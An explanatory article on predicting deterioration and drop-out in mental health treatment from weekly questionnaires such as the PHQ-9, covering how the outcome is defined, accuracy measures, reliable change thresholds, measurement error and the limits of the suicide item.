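# Predicting deterioration and drop-out from digital mental health questionnaires with machine learning

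## How questionnaire monitoring works and what a prediction could add

Routine outcome monitoring is the regular collection of patients' symptom scores during treatment for the clinician to use. In mental health care, patients fill in short questionnaires themselves, now often online, once a week or before each appointment. One of the best-known systems grew out of a consulting job for an American managed-care company. Lambert (2015) recalls in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* that the company wanted to find patients who were not responding to therapy without having to supervise every therapist, and that his group began work on a questionnaire for this purpose in 1992.

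A service that monitors its patients accumulates records of thousands of finished treatments, including the weekly scores and how each one ended. Machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote, can use these records to make forecasts for patients still in treatment. How useful a forecast is depends partly on what staff can already see without it.

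### One patient, week by week

Anna, an invented patient with depression, is starting twelve weeks of guided internet cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT helps people change the habits of thought and behaviour that keep their symptoms going. In the guided internet version, patients work through online modules while a therapist supports them, mostly by written messages. Anna's service is also invented, but it copies most of the routines that *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* (Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2025) describes at the Internet Psychiatry Clinic in Stockholm.

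Every Sunday Anna logs in and fills in two questionnaires. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) measures depression with nine items, such as "Little interest or pleasure in doing things". For each item, Anna marks how often the problem has bothered her over the past two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total runs from 0 to 27, and a higher total means worse symptoms. Clinicians commonly read 10 or more as at least moderate depression. The Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7 (GAD-7) has seven items with the same four answers, so its total runs from 0 to 21. The Stockholm clinic measures depression with a different scale, the self-report version of the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS-S). It runs from 0 to 54, so a score of 14 doesn't mean the same thing as a 14 on the PHQ-9.

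Anna's PHQ-9 total is 16 before treatment, then 15, 13, 14 and 17 over the first four weeks. The platform adds up her answers as soon as she sends them and plots the total, but nobody looks at the graph on Sundays. Her therapist logs in on a few weekdays, has ten to fifteen minutes a week for her, and must answer her messages within 48 hours on weekdays. He will probably see the 17 on Monday or Tuesday, next to a homework report in which Anna writes that she had a hard week.

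The Stockholm platform alerts him when a patient scores 4 to 6 on the MADRS-S item about suicidal thoughts, and staff then phone the patient as soon as they can. It also alerts him when a patient has been inactive for more than a week or has sent in homework. These alerts follow fixed rules about things that have already happened. They don't help him interpret Anna's score of 17, which is one point worse than when she started. With eight weeks to go, he has to guess whether she is having a bad week or the treatment isn't working.

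### Where services monitor, and where they don't

The largest questionnaire monitoring programme is probably NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for depression and anxiety, where patients give scores at each session. According to NHS Digital, the service received 1.17 million referrals in 2025-26, and 674,683 referrals completed a course of treatment, with an average of 8.6 sessions. The service can publish results every month because it holds a first and a last score for its patients. Of the 58,029 courses that ended in June 2026, 68.5% brought reliable improvement, meaning a fall in score too large to attribute to measurement error. NHS Digital gives the national target as 68%.

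Guided internet CBT is a smaller setting but more convenient for prediction, since everyone follows much the same programme and the platform stores everything they do in it. A third setting is ordinary talking therapy by video, with questionnaires that patients answer from home between appointments. McAlister, Baez and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors and Correlates of Depression and Anxiety Symptom Trajectories*, analysed data from 365,741 adults at Rula Health, an American company that provides such therapy and employs several of the paper's authors. Average PHQ-9 scores fell from 9.4 to 6.4 within twelve visits, with nearly all of the drop in the first five. Although all patients were offered monitoring, only 63% had a depression score at the start, and the researchers could calculate a change for just 45%.

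Monitoring is still uncommon elsewhere. McAlister and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 20% of mental health practitioners use it consistently, and that 5% use it as often as guidance recommends. Psychiatrists may use it even less. Rush (2026) reports in *Measurement-Informed Psychiatric Care* that in 2019 only 8% of psychiatrists in US Veterans Affairs hospitals consistently measured outcomes for at least half their patients, and that about half of British psychiatrists still do not routinely use outcome measures to guide treatment. The data available for building models therefore come mostly from short treatments for depression and anxiety, in services that had already adopted monitoring.

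### How often treatment fails, and how rarely therapists see it coming

Bjurner and colleagues estimate that 30 to 60% of patients do not improve significantly and 5 to 10% get worse. The first range is wide because both the setting and the definition of improvement vary. Lambert estimated in his *Presidential address* (2007) that 35 to 40% of patients get no benefit in clinical trials, where patients are screened and therapists are closely supervised. He later wrote that the figure is nearer 60% in routine care.

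The disorder matters too. Forsell (2020), in *Adaptive Treatment Strategies in Internet-delivered Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, a doctoral thesis from the Stockholm group, counted a treatment as failed if the patient's score had neither halved nor dropped below the cut-off for remission. Among 4,310 patients about half failed by that standard, but the rate was 24% for panic disorder and 77% for social anxiety. Just over 4% deteriorated. (A worse score at the end doesn't prove that the therapy did the damage. People also lose jobs and partners during treatment.)

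Therapists tend to expect much better outcomes. Lambert cites surveys in which they estimate that about 85% of their patients do well, and in which 90% place themselves in the top quarter of their profession.

The claim that therapists cannot foresee deterioration comes largely from one experiment, reported by Hannan and colleagues (2005) in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*. According to Lambert, who worked on it, 40 therapists, half of them trainees and half experienced, predicted after every session for three weeks whether the client would leave treatment worse off than at the start. They knew that their predictions would be compared with a statistical method's and which questionnaire would measure the outcome, though they did not see the clients' scores. The researchers also reminded them that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate. Of 550 clients, 40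 deteriorated. The therapists predicted deterioration for only three clients and were right about one, and a trainee made that correct prediction.

The statistical method, which compared each client's scores with the expected course of recovery, did far better, although accounts differ on how much. Lambert, a partner in the firm that sells the questionnaire, says it caught 36 of the 40 clients who deteriorated. According to the original abstract, it caught all of them, 85% by the third session. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, a later paper describing the experiment, reports 36 deteriorations among 492 patients, so perhaps the method caught every case for which it had enough scores.

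The comparison was a little unfair to the therapists. Someone who must answer yes or no, and who knows that only one client in twelve will get worse, is usually right to answer no. Asking for probabilities might have revealed worries that a yes-or-no question hid. Still, other evidence also suggests that therapists miss deterioration. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) examined therapists' notes from 70 sessions at an American university counselling centre in which the client's score was clearly worse than at intake. Only 21% of the notes mentioned any worsening. Among clients whose score had worsened by at least 30 points on a 180-point scale since the previous session, the share was 32%. Therapists may, however, have noticed changes that they didn't write down.

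Forsell's thesis examines how well therapists predict outcomes in internet treatment. In the fourth week, fourteen therapists filled in a prediction form for each of 897 consecutive patients. They never correctly predicted a deterioration. They predicted most other outcomes better than chance, but statistical models that used only symptom scores were on average 9.5% more accurate. The therapists expected good outcomes about twice as often as these occurred, except for remission from social anxiety, which they predicted about as often as it happened. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Their platform collects scores every week, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain their errors. The study was later published in a journal as *Accuracy of Therapists' Predictions of Outcome in Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavior Therapy* (Forsell, Mattsson and colleagues).

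Machine-learning models do not always predict better than clinicians. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, which studied treatment for self-injury, clinicians predicted correctly for 63% of patients and a model for 67%, a difference well within chance. With only about 130 patients, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that therapists' record in predicting deterioration, a rare event, may not hold for every other outcome.

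### Describing, forecasting, recommending

Software can describe Anna's score of 17, forecast where she will end up, or recommend what her therapist should do. The tool that Bjurner and colleagues built for their trial does all three on one screen. The graph of her weekly scores is a description, which is correct if her answers are. The forecast next to it shows her predicted score at the end of treatment, with a narrow range that should contain the true result half the time and a wide one that should contain it nine times in ten. A forecast can be wrong even when every answer is accurate, so someone has to check it against patients whose outcomes are known.

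The screen also shows a colour with an instruction for the therapist. Green means spending about ten minutes a week on the patient, and dark red means phoning her as soon as possible to find out what is going wrong. Even if the forecasts were perfect, these instructions could be wrong, because a phone call might not help patients who are heading for treatment failure. Only an experiment that compares patients with and without the tool can show whether following the instructions helps.

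*Using outcome feedback in psychological therapy* (Delgadillo, Lucock and de Jong, 2015), a guide for NHS therapists, explains a chart that compares each score with the range in which 80% of similar past patients fell at the same session. A patient whose score is above the upper limit is "not on track". This label describes her current score, but it is easy to mistake for a forecast that she will do badly. In the guide's own example, a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder was not on track from session 2 to session 6 and then suddenly improved.

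Rush worries about scores dictating treatment. He believes measurements should inform decisions, but clinicians and patients should make them. He describes a friend whose health system required that 80% of patients with a PHQ score over 10 be on medication.

### Counting right and wrong flags

The Stockholm group trained its model on the scores, log-ins, homework, messages and treatment outcomes of more than 6,000 former patients. An algorithm searched these training data for patterns associated with success or failure, and the resulting model runs every night on the records of current patients. Its prediction for Anna is an estimate based on how people with similar records fared. Someone must choose a cut-off to turn this estimate into a flag, and any cut-off will produce mistakes.

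Suppose a model tries to predict who will get worse, and 100 patients finish treatment. The numbers are invented.

| | Got worse | Did not get worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of patients in whom the event happens, is 10%. Sensitivity is the share of those patients whom the model flagged, which is 7 of 10, or 70%. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it did not flag, which is 72 of 90, or 80%. A therapist who sees a flag needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who get worse. Here it is 7 of 25, or 28%. Staff who phone every flagged patient will make 25 calls, 18 of them to people who were not going to deteriorate, and will miss three who were.

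Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classified correctly, is 79%, but a model that never flags anybody would score 90%. Hannan's therapists were right about 509 of their 550 clients, or 93%, yet missed 39 of the 40 who deteriorated. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 75% in the table and 50% for the model that never flags. (Forsell's thesis prints a formula that averages two other quantities and gives 47.5% for a similar case, so it is worth checking how a paper defines the term.) Sensitivity alone can be just as misleading, since flagging everyone catches 100% of deteriorating clients. Catching 90% or 100% of them is impressive only if the method doesn't flag most of the other clients.

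The positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

If sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 80% in every case, Forsell's rates imply that a flag for treatment failure would be right 92% of the time in social anxiety and 53% of the time in panic disorder. A flag for deterioration, which has a base rate of 4%, would be right about 13% of the time.

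## Defining the outcome to predict

A flag's value depends heavily on the base rate of the event it predicts, so developers have to define that event before choosing an algorithm. Buyers have to find out which definition the developers used, because people in this field use the word "deterioration" for several different things.

### Four outcomes under one name

Reliable deterioration is a rise in score larger than measurement error would plausibly produce. English services set the threshold at 6 points on the PHQ-9, so Anna, who started at 16, would have to score at least 22 to count as having deteriorated.

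A patient can fail treatment without getting worse. In *Clinically sufficient classification accuracy and key predictors of treatment failure*, Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues (2022) evaluated a classifier that identified patients likely to fail a nine-week internet course for insomnia. Their scale runs from 0 to 28, and treatment failed if the patient's score neither fell by more than 7 points nor ended below 8. Someone who went from 15 to 8 would count as a failure even though her score had almost halved, as would someone who stayed at 15 or rose to 20. Forsell and colleagues reasoned that a patient who is still unwell at the end might have done better with more intensive care. That is a sensible reason to want a warning, but the warning doesn't specifically predict worsening. A patient can also deteriorate without counting as a failure. Someone who rises from 2 to 9 on the PHQ-9 has reliably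 deteriorated but is still below the usual cut-off of 10.

Only patients who have recovered can relapse. Relapse often happens after treatment has ended and the weekly questionnaires have stopped, so predicting it requires scores collected months after discharge. *Exploring the Prevalence and Predictors of Deterioration* (Perez Morales, 2024), a doctoral thesis on brief CBT in English services, cites studies with relapse rates of up to 59% at follow-ups of six to eighteen months.

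A crisis, such as a suicide attempt or an emergency admission, may not show up in questionnaire scores. According to version 7.1 of NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies manual*, standard risk questions, such as the PHQ-9 item on suicidal thoughts, are very poor predictors when clinicians use them alone. Of the people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services, four in five were rated "low risk" at their last contact. NHS England therefore wants clinicians to stop sorting patients into low, medium and high risk and to agree a safety plan with everyone. A vendor shouldn't sell a model of symptom scores as a suicide alarm. Staff at the Stockholm clinic phone anyone who reports serious suicidal thoughts, which doesn't require a prediction.

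Researchers also conflate these outcomes. Perez Morales notes that "deterioration" can cover treatment failure, non-response and relapse. Hannan and colleagues asked therapists to predict deterioration in their experiment, but the paper's title refers to clients at risk for "treatment failure".

### How common each outcome is

Perez Morales analysed 63,481 patients who had brief CBT, mostly guided self-help, in 16 NHS services. *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) gives figures from a smaller but more tightly controlled study, a trial in eight NHS trusts in which 1,057 patients received usual care. The most complete source on recovery, meaning a move from above the clinical cut-off to below it, is NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors* (2026).

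| Outcome at the end of treatment | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable rise on the PHQ-9 | Brief CBT, Perez Morales | 3.6% |
| Reliable rise on the GAD-7 | Same patients | 6% |
| Reliable rise on either scale | Usual care, Delgadillo and colleagues | 7.2% |
| Treatment failure | Internet CBT for insomnia, Forsell and colleagues | 33% |
| No recovery | Eligible courses ending in March 2026, NHS England | 48.8% |
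| No reliable change on the PHQ-9 | Brief CBT, Perez Morales | 49% |

In Perez Morales's sample, about 47% of patients reliably improved on the PHQ-9. Of the rest, roughly 93% stayed much the same and 7% got worse. A model trained to identify everyone who did not improve therefore learns mostly to identify people whose scores barely changed. It may be useful, since patients who are stuck also need a different plan, but its accuracy is a poor measure of how well it identifies the few who are getting worse.

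Developers have a practical reason to predict treatment failure instead of deterioration, which is much rarer. At the rates in Forsell's thesis, treatment would have failed for about 3,000 of 6,000 former patients and only about 250 would have deteriorated, so an algorithm would have twelve times as many failures to learn from. In *Forecasting Depressive Symptom Deterioration Using Wearable Sensor Data and LSTM Models*, Haley (2025) tried to predict a rise of at least 5 points on the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without the item on suicidal thoughts) from sleep, steps and heart rate recorded by wristbands for 623 people with a history of depression. The model didn't identify a single deterioration. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random person who worsened above a random person who did not, was 0.50, no better than chance. A simpler regression was no more useful.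 Haley attributes the poor predictions to both gaps in the data and the rarity of deterioration, so the result doesn't show that weekly questionnaire scores would fail in the same way.

Changing the definition can also multiply the deterioration rate within one dataset. Perez Morales used machine learning to estimate what each patient's score would have been after the same time on a waiting list, and compared the real scores with these estimates. On the PHQ-9, 16.8% of patients deteriorated by this method, compared with 3.6% by the usual rule. But Perez Morales defines both types of deterioration in the thesis as requiring a reliable rise from baseline, which would cap the total at 3.6%. The higher figure presumably includes smaller rises, and would be risky to use as a base rate.

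### When a rise is more than measurement error

Trials usually report average change, which doesn't show how each person fared. *Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) proposed testing whether a single client's change is larger than the questionnaire's measurement error could explain. *Reliable change and the reliable change index* (Blampied, 2022) goes through the derivation.

Any score is a true score plus some error. The questionnaire's reliability, *r*, is the share of the variation between patients that reflects real differences, so the remaining share, 1 − *r*, is error. If the scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of *SD*, the errors have a standard deviation of

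$$SEM = SD \times \sqrt{1 - r}$$

which statisticians call the standard error of measurement. A change involves two scores, each with its own error. The variances of independent errors add up, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times as large as the SEM. If errors follow a bell curve, 95% of the differences that arise from error alone lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. The threshold is therefore

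$$\text{threshold} = 1.96 \times SD \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{1 - r}$$

For example, with an SD of 5.5 and a reliability of 0.84, the SEM is 5.5 × √(1 − 0.84) = 2.2 points, and the threshold is 1.96 × √2 × 2.2 = 6.1 points. The table below uses the spread of starting scores in Perez Morales's sample and the reliabilities quoted in the thesis, then varies the reliability to show how far the threshold moves.

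| Scale | SD | Reliability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, illustrative values | 5.5 | 0.84 | 6.1 |
| PHQ-9, values in Perez Morales | 6.14 | 0.86 | 6.4 |
| PHQ-9, slightly lower reliability | 6.14 | 0.84 | 6.8 |
| PHQ-9, higher reliability | 6.14 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| GAD-7, values in Perez Morales | 4.99 | 0.88 | 4.8 |

Questionnaire scores are whole numbers, so researchers generally round the threshold to the nearest point. A drop in reliability from 0.86 to 0.84 is therefore enough to raise the threshold from 6 to 7.

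Researchers disagree about which reliability figure to use. Jacobson and Truax recommended test-retest reliability, which measures how well scores agree when the same people answer twice. Many later researchers have used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items agree with one another on a single occasion and is much easier to find. The 0.86 for the PHQ-9 is a Cronbach's alpha. Blampied reports a recent argument that only test-retest figures over short intervals are acceptable, and asks psychometricians for authoritative advice.

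The SD and the reliability also have to come from comparable groups of patients. Suppose a trial admits only people of similar severity, and the SD falls to 4. Using this SD with the published reliability of 0.86 gives a threshold of 4.1, which is too low because the questionnaire is no more precise than before. When patients resemble one another, real differences make up a smaller share of the variation in scores, so the reliability falls too, here to about 0.67. With that value the threshold is 6.4 again.

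For the GAD-7, the formula gives 5 after rounding, and Delgadillo and colleagues used 5 in their trial. NHS England and Perez Morales use 4. A rise of 4 points would meet a 90% standard (1.645 in place of 1.96) but not the conventional 95%. The looser threshold may partly explain why more patients deteriorated on the GAD-7 than on the PHQ-9. Two services using different thresholds could report different deterioration rates for identical patients.

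Measurement error alone can produce a rise that counts as reliable. Among patients whose true score has not changed, it will push about 2.5% over the exact threshold, or about 3% over a 6-point threshold if the exact value is 6.4. If half of Perez Morales's patients had not truly changed, error would account for a reliable rise in about 1.6% of the whole sample, nearly half of the 3.6% who apparently got worse. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that a model predicting reliable deterioration has to learn from labels that are often wrong.

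A reliable change is not necessarily an important one. Jacobson and Truax counted a change as clinically significant only if it was reliable and also moved the client out of the range of people with the disorder or into the normal range. NHS England's measure of reliable recovery combines two similar conditions. In March 2026, 48.4% of eligible patients achieved reliable recovery, compared with 51.2% for recovery alone. The difference consists of people who crossed the cut-off without a reliable improvement.

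### Patients with no room to get worse

The maximum PHQ-9 score is 27, so a patient who starts at 22 or above cannot meet the 6-point threshold for deterioration. A patient who starts at 21 can meet it only by answering "nearly every day" to all nine items. The GAD-7 has a maximum of 21 and a threshold of 4 points, so patients who start at 18 or above cannot meet that threshold.

If starting scores followed a bell curve with the mean (14.7) and SD (6.14) of Perez Morales's sample, about 13% of patients would start at 22 or more on the PHQ-9. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say their trial may have underestimated deterioration as a result.

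A model trained on such data will predict that the sickest patients have no risk of deterioration, because the label can't record it, even though they probably can get worse. It could then show a green, low-risk rating for someone with a score of 25. The usual remedy is to leave these patients out of both training and testing and to make clear that the prediction doesn't apply to them. They still need a separate rule, such as a review if their score hasn't fallen by a certain week. NHS England makes a comparable correction at the lower end of the scale. Its recovery rate for March 2026 leaves out 2,448 referrals that were already below the clinical cut-off at the start.

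### Compared with when, by when, and on which scale

Anna's 17 is 1 point above her starting score, 3 points above last week's and 4 points above her best. If she had instead improved to 8 and then gone back up to 14, she would have reliably deteriorated compared with her best week but would be slightly better than at the start. The starting score is the natural reference for judging whether treatment helped. Comparing with recent weeks catches setbacks sooner, but making many comparisons increases the chance that measurement error causes a false alarm. A patient who never truly changes has about a 3% chance of a false reliable rise in one comparison, and about a one in three chance of at least one false rise over twelve week-to-week comparisons. Weekly PHQ-9 scores also overlap, because each questionnaire asks about the past two weeks.

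The outcome also needs a time horizon. NHS England uses each patient's last available score, which gives it outcomes for 98.5% of people who have a course of treatment. A model trained on that outcome would be predicting a score at session 3 for one patient and at session 20 for another. A fixed window, such as the next four weeks, makes the predictions comparable, but the outcome is unknown for patients who don't fill in a questionnaire within it.

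A prediction must also come early enough to act on. Forsell and colleagues made theirs in the fourth week of a nine-week treatment. By then, patients who were keeping up had started restricting their time in bed, a central and demanding part of the treatment. Therapists could therefore see who was falling behind or rejecting the idea, and they still had five weeks to change course.

Delgadillo and colleagues counted a patient as deteriorated if either the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 rose reliably, so a patient whose depression score fell by 10 and whose anxiety score rose by 5 counted as deteriorated. Counting a rise on either scale catches more patients than using one scale, but it also raises the base rate for the same patients, so anyone comparing two models needs to know which rule each builder used. NHS England bases its deterioration figures on the PHQ-9 plus a scale for the patient's main problem,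 such as the Social Phobia Inventory for social anxiety, and uses the GAD-7 only if that scale is missing. The GAD-7 has no questions about fear or avoidance of social situations, and many people with disabling social anxiety score below its cut-off. A model of GAD-7 scores could therefore miss a worsening in the problem that brought such a patient to treatment.

### A well-specified target from cancer care

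*Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (Yuan, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for patients on chemotherapy and similar drugs. It was developed using records from a Toronto cancer centre, where patients rate nine symptoms, including pain, nausea, depression and anxiety, from 0 to 10. Before each treatment, the system estimates the probability that a given symptom will rise by 3 or more points within the next 30 days.

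Clinicians commonly read 0 on this scale as no symptom, 1 to 3 as mild, 4 to 6 as moderate and 7 to 10 as severe, so a 3-point rise always moves a patient into a worse category. The researchers chose this threshold because it matters clinically, rather than deriving it from measurement error. They also tested a 1-point rise, the smallest that earlier work had found to be meaningful, and a 4-point rise. The choice of threshold barely affected the AUC.

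The researchers excluded treatments from both the training and test data if the symptom was already severe beforehand. The scale's ceiling didn't require excluding all of these, since a patient at 7 could still rise to 10, but a clinician doesn't need a forecast to notice a symptom that is already severe. From the training data alone, they also removed treatments after which the symptom worsened the very next day, to make the system look for early signs instead of changes already under way. Those cases stayed in the test data, so the evaluation still covered the rises a clinic would see.

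Depending on the symptom, a rise of this size followed 7.7 to 13.7% of treatments, and 24.8 to 40.4% of patients had one at some point. Both are correct base rates, but the per-treatment rate applies to a tool that makes a new prediction before every treatment. A vendor who quotes the per-patient rate will make such a tool look more useful than it is. On later patients from the same centre, the AUC was modest, ranging from 0.66 for breathlessness to 0.73 for drowsiness. Emergency visits were significantly more common after alarms for three of the nine symptoms: breathlessness, depression and anxiety. Symptom rises and crises are evidently related, but a model that predicts one is a poor substitute for a model that predicts the other.

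Anna's service could define its target in the same way. Every Sunday, the model would estimate the probability that a patient's PHQ-9 score will be at least 6 points above her starting score at any time in the next four weeks. It would do this for each patient who started at 21 or below and has not yet risen by 6 points. For Anna, the target is a score of 22 or more by week 8. The service would also have to decide what to record if she stops answering. In Toronto, about 24% of the treatments with a symptom score beforehand had none afterwards, so it was unknown whether those patients had got worse.

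## How self-reported scores mislead a model

In Anna's service, patients' own answers supply both the target the model will predict and most of the data it will learn from. An error in those answers can therefore misrepresent both how a patient is doing now and how she turned out. Random errors average out over thousands of patients, but collecting more data of the same kind won't remove errors that push scores in one direction.

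### Scores that rise and fall back on their own

A person may score 14 one Sunday and 17 the next because they slept badly or had an argument that afternoon. *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts* (Wang, Marchese and colleagues, 2026) reports monthly PHQ-9 scores from 1,434 German adults over half a year. About 79% of the variation in scores came from differences between people and 21% from changes within the same person. The overall SD was 5.73, so one person's monthly scores typically varied by 2.6 points around their own average. If the changes followed a bell curve, about one person in twenty would score at least 6 points higher than the month before. Some of them would really be getting worse, but a model couldn't identify them from the score alone.

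To help tell random error from real change, a developer can check what usually follows a rise in scores. If scores move only because of random error, a rise tends to reverse, and the correlation between consecutive changes is about −0.5. Real improvement or deterioration tends to persist, so the correlation is closer to zero or positive.

This tendency to fall back makes alerts look more helpful than they are. Suppose 1,000 patients all have a true PHQ-9 score of 15 that never changes, and measurement error has an SD of 2.2 points, as in the earlier example. If the service flags scores of 19 or more, it will flag about 56 patients in any one week, with an average score of about 19.5. A week later those patients will average about 15, because their high scores were due only to chance. If therapists phoned all of them in between, the 4.5-point drop would look like an effect of the calls in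 a before-and-after comparison.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When average scores are stable, the expected size of the effect depends on *r*, the correlation between scores on the two occasions:

$$\text{expected next score} = \text{mean} + r \times (\text{current score} - \text{mean})$$

In the German panel, where the mean was 6.18 and *r* about 0.79, someone who scores 16 one month should score about 14 the next, even without help. Anna's five scores average 15. If her depression hasn't changed, 15 is a better guess for next Sunday than 17, whether or not her therapist phones.

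A service can measure the effect before it switches an alert on by applying the rule to old records, from a time when nobody saw flags. It then checks how much the patients the rule would have flagged improved by the following week. Once the alert is running, a fair test needs a randomly chosen group of flagged patients whose therapists don't see the flag.

### First answers and later ones

People often report more distress the first time they answer a set of questions than they do later, for no apparent reason. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for this "initial elevation" in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*. One group found it for negative moods in four studies, with small to medium effects, and another found a strong effect in several thousand students. Small to medium conventionally means 0.2 to 0.5 SDs, or roughly 1 to 3 points on the PHQ-9. Most of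 this research used surveys about momentary feelings, so the figure may not apply to the PHQ-9. However, *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no initial elevation.

An inflated first score does more harm than an inflated later one, because services measure change from it. If Anna's 16 should have been 14, she has to get 8 points worse, not 6, before the service records a deterioration, and she will seem to have improved by 2 points before treatment has had any effect. People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, so regression to the mean adds to the early drop. A service can measure this drop by asking patients to fill in the questionnaire twice before treatment starts. If scores fall from the first to the second, the second is the safer baseline.

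Answering the same questions repeatedly can also change what they mean to a patient. Stone and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who kept answering items about anxiety began to set a higher standard for calling themselves anxious. That would lower their scores even if their anxiety stayed the same. Therapy could have a similar effect, since it teaches people to think differently about their symptoms.

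Researchers test for such shifts by checking whether each item stays related to the underlying condition in the same way over time. If it does, the scale has measurement invariance, and a change in the total is easier to interpret. The evidence is mixed. *Measuring depression over time ... or not?* found that four common depression scales lacked invariance. In *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression*, a study of adolescents in hospital, the items of another self-report scale also changed in how strongly they reflected depression. The PHQ-9 showed invariance over all six months in the German panel. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample* found that PHQ-8 assessments at 2, 4, 6 and 12 months were comparable with each other but not with the one at baseline, which is another reason for caution about first scores. A developer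 can test for the problem by training one model with the first score and one without it, and checking whether the forecasts change much.

### Careless answers

Some people fill in questionnaires without reading them, often by giving the same answer to every item. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.1% of a mental health chatbot's users had done this on the PHQ-9. The researchers, who work for the company that makes the chatbot, then used a language model to search 750 users' conversations for statements that contradicted their questionnaires, such as complaints of insomnia from someone who had reported no trouble sleeping. The search found contradictions for 10.1% of users, and for a third of those who had scored 0 to 4. The lowest scores therefore look the least trustworthy, although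 some users may have changed during the week of conversations that followed the questionnaire, and the language model may have misjudged others.

In Wang and colleagues' raw data, the rate of identical answers was about 20%, but they excluded only the 56 people who gave them in all six months. This was sensible, because many people in a general sample have no symptoms and can truthfully answer "not at all" nine times. The same form is worth checking when it comes from a patient in week 3 of treatment for depression.

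Very fast answers can be another sign of careless responding. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* analysed 33,626 short surveys in which students typically took 3.9 seconds per item. When they took a second or less, their ratings of "anxious" and "relaxed" no longer moved in opposite directions, so they probably weren't reading. Only 0.13% of surveys were that fast, but carelessness can grow over time. In their review, Stone and colleagues cite a study in which the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 surveys in a week. Honest people also speed up with practice. In another dataset in the review, from 706 adults, response times fell by 32% within a week. A fixed minimum response time would therefore flag more honest patients as treatment goes on.

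The PHQ-9 has no pairs of opposite items, so a developer has to detect careless answers from timing and the pattern of answers. Marking one column all the way down gives a total of 0, 9, 18 or 27, so a spike at any of these totals is suspicious. A careless 9 is a particular problem because it is just below the cut-off of 10, and the service may count the patient as recovered. *More than just noise* argues that careless answers have systematic effects beyond random error. For example, if a patient who is bored by week 10 marks "not at all" throughout, the model will record a success.

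### Physical illness and medication

Four of the nine PHQ-9 items ask about sleep, tiredness, appetite and being slowed down or restless. Depression affects all four, but so do thyroid disease, chronic pain, chemotherapy and many common drugs. A patient who marks all four "nearly every day" scores 12, above the usual cut-off, without reporting any low mood.

Questions about bodily symptoms contribute a lot to total scores. Among Tieleman and colleagues' users, the average answer on tiredness was 2.13 out of 3, slightly higher than the 2.01 for low mood. Wang and colleagues found that a statistical model with a separate factor for the four bodily symptoms fitted the answers better than one with a single depression factor, although general depression still accounted for more than 80% of the reliable variation. Neither study measured how many points illness or medication adds, so services have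 no ready-made correction to apply.

The developer can look for rises that come entirely from these four items, especially just after a new diagnosis or prescription. Giving the model each item's score as well as the total lets it learn that such a rise may have a different outlook. The separate scores also help the therapist, who can ask about a new medication before changing the therapy.

### What the suicide item misses and what it falsely flags

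The ninth item of the PHQ-9 asks how often patients have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Across large groups, it predicts suicidal behaviour well. Psychiatric News (2013) reported a study of outpatients at a Seattle health system in which 0.4% of those who answered "not at all" attempted suicide within a year, compared with 4% of those who answered "nearly every day". According to *PHQ-9 and Suicide Prevention*, a summary of the same research by the American suicide prevention centre SPRC, the 13% of patients who reported such thoughts on more than half the days accounted for 53% of attempts. But the item fails as an alarm for individuals, since 96% of patients who answered "nearly every day" did not attempt suicide that year.

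Some people with suicidal thoughts answer "not at all" because they are ashamed or fear what staff will do. Others answer truthfully and become suicidal later. The Seattle researchers found that risk kept growing for several months after the questionnaire. Misses are common in several settings:

- Over a third of suicide attempts and deaths in earlier research followed an answer of "not at all", according to Ludman, Simon and colleagues (2018), in *Reevaluating Sensitivity of Self-Reported Suicidal Ideation*.
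- Among adolescents who attempted suicide within a year, 67.9% had not reported any such thoughts, according to *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*.
- Of 116 hospital patients whom questionnaires designed to detect suicide risk had identified, 73 did not report these thoughts on the PHQ-9, according to *Limitations of screening for depression as a proxy for suicide risk*.

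Ludman and colleagues also give a reason to think the rate is lower among adults. They looked up the medical records for 51 apparent misses, in which a diagnosis of self-inflicted injury or poisoning had followed a "not at all" within 60 days. Only 16 were clearly deliberate. Many of the others were miscoded events such as insect bites or reactions to medicines. They could not find attempts that never reached a doctor, so their review could only lower the rate.

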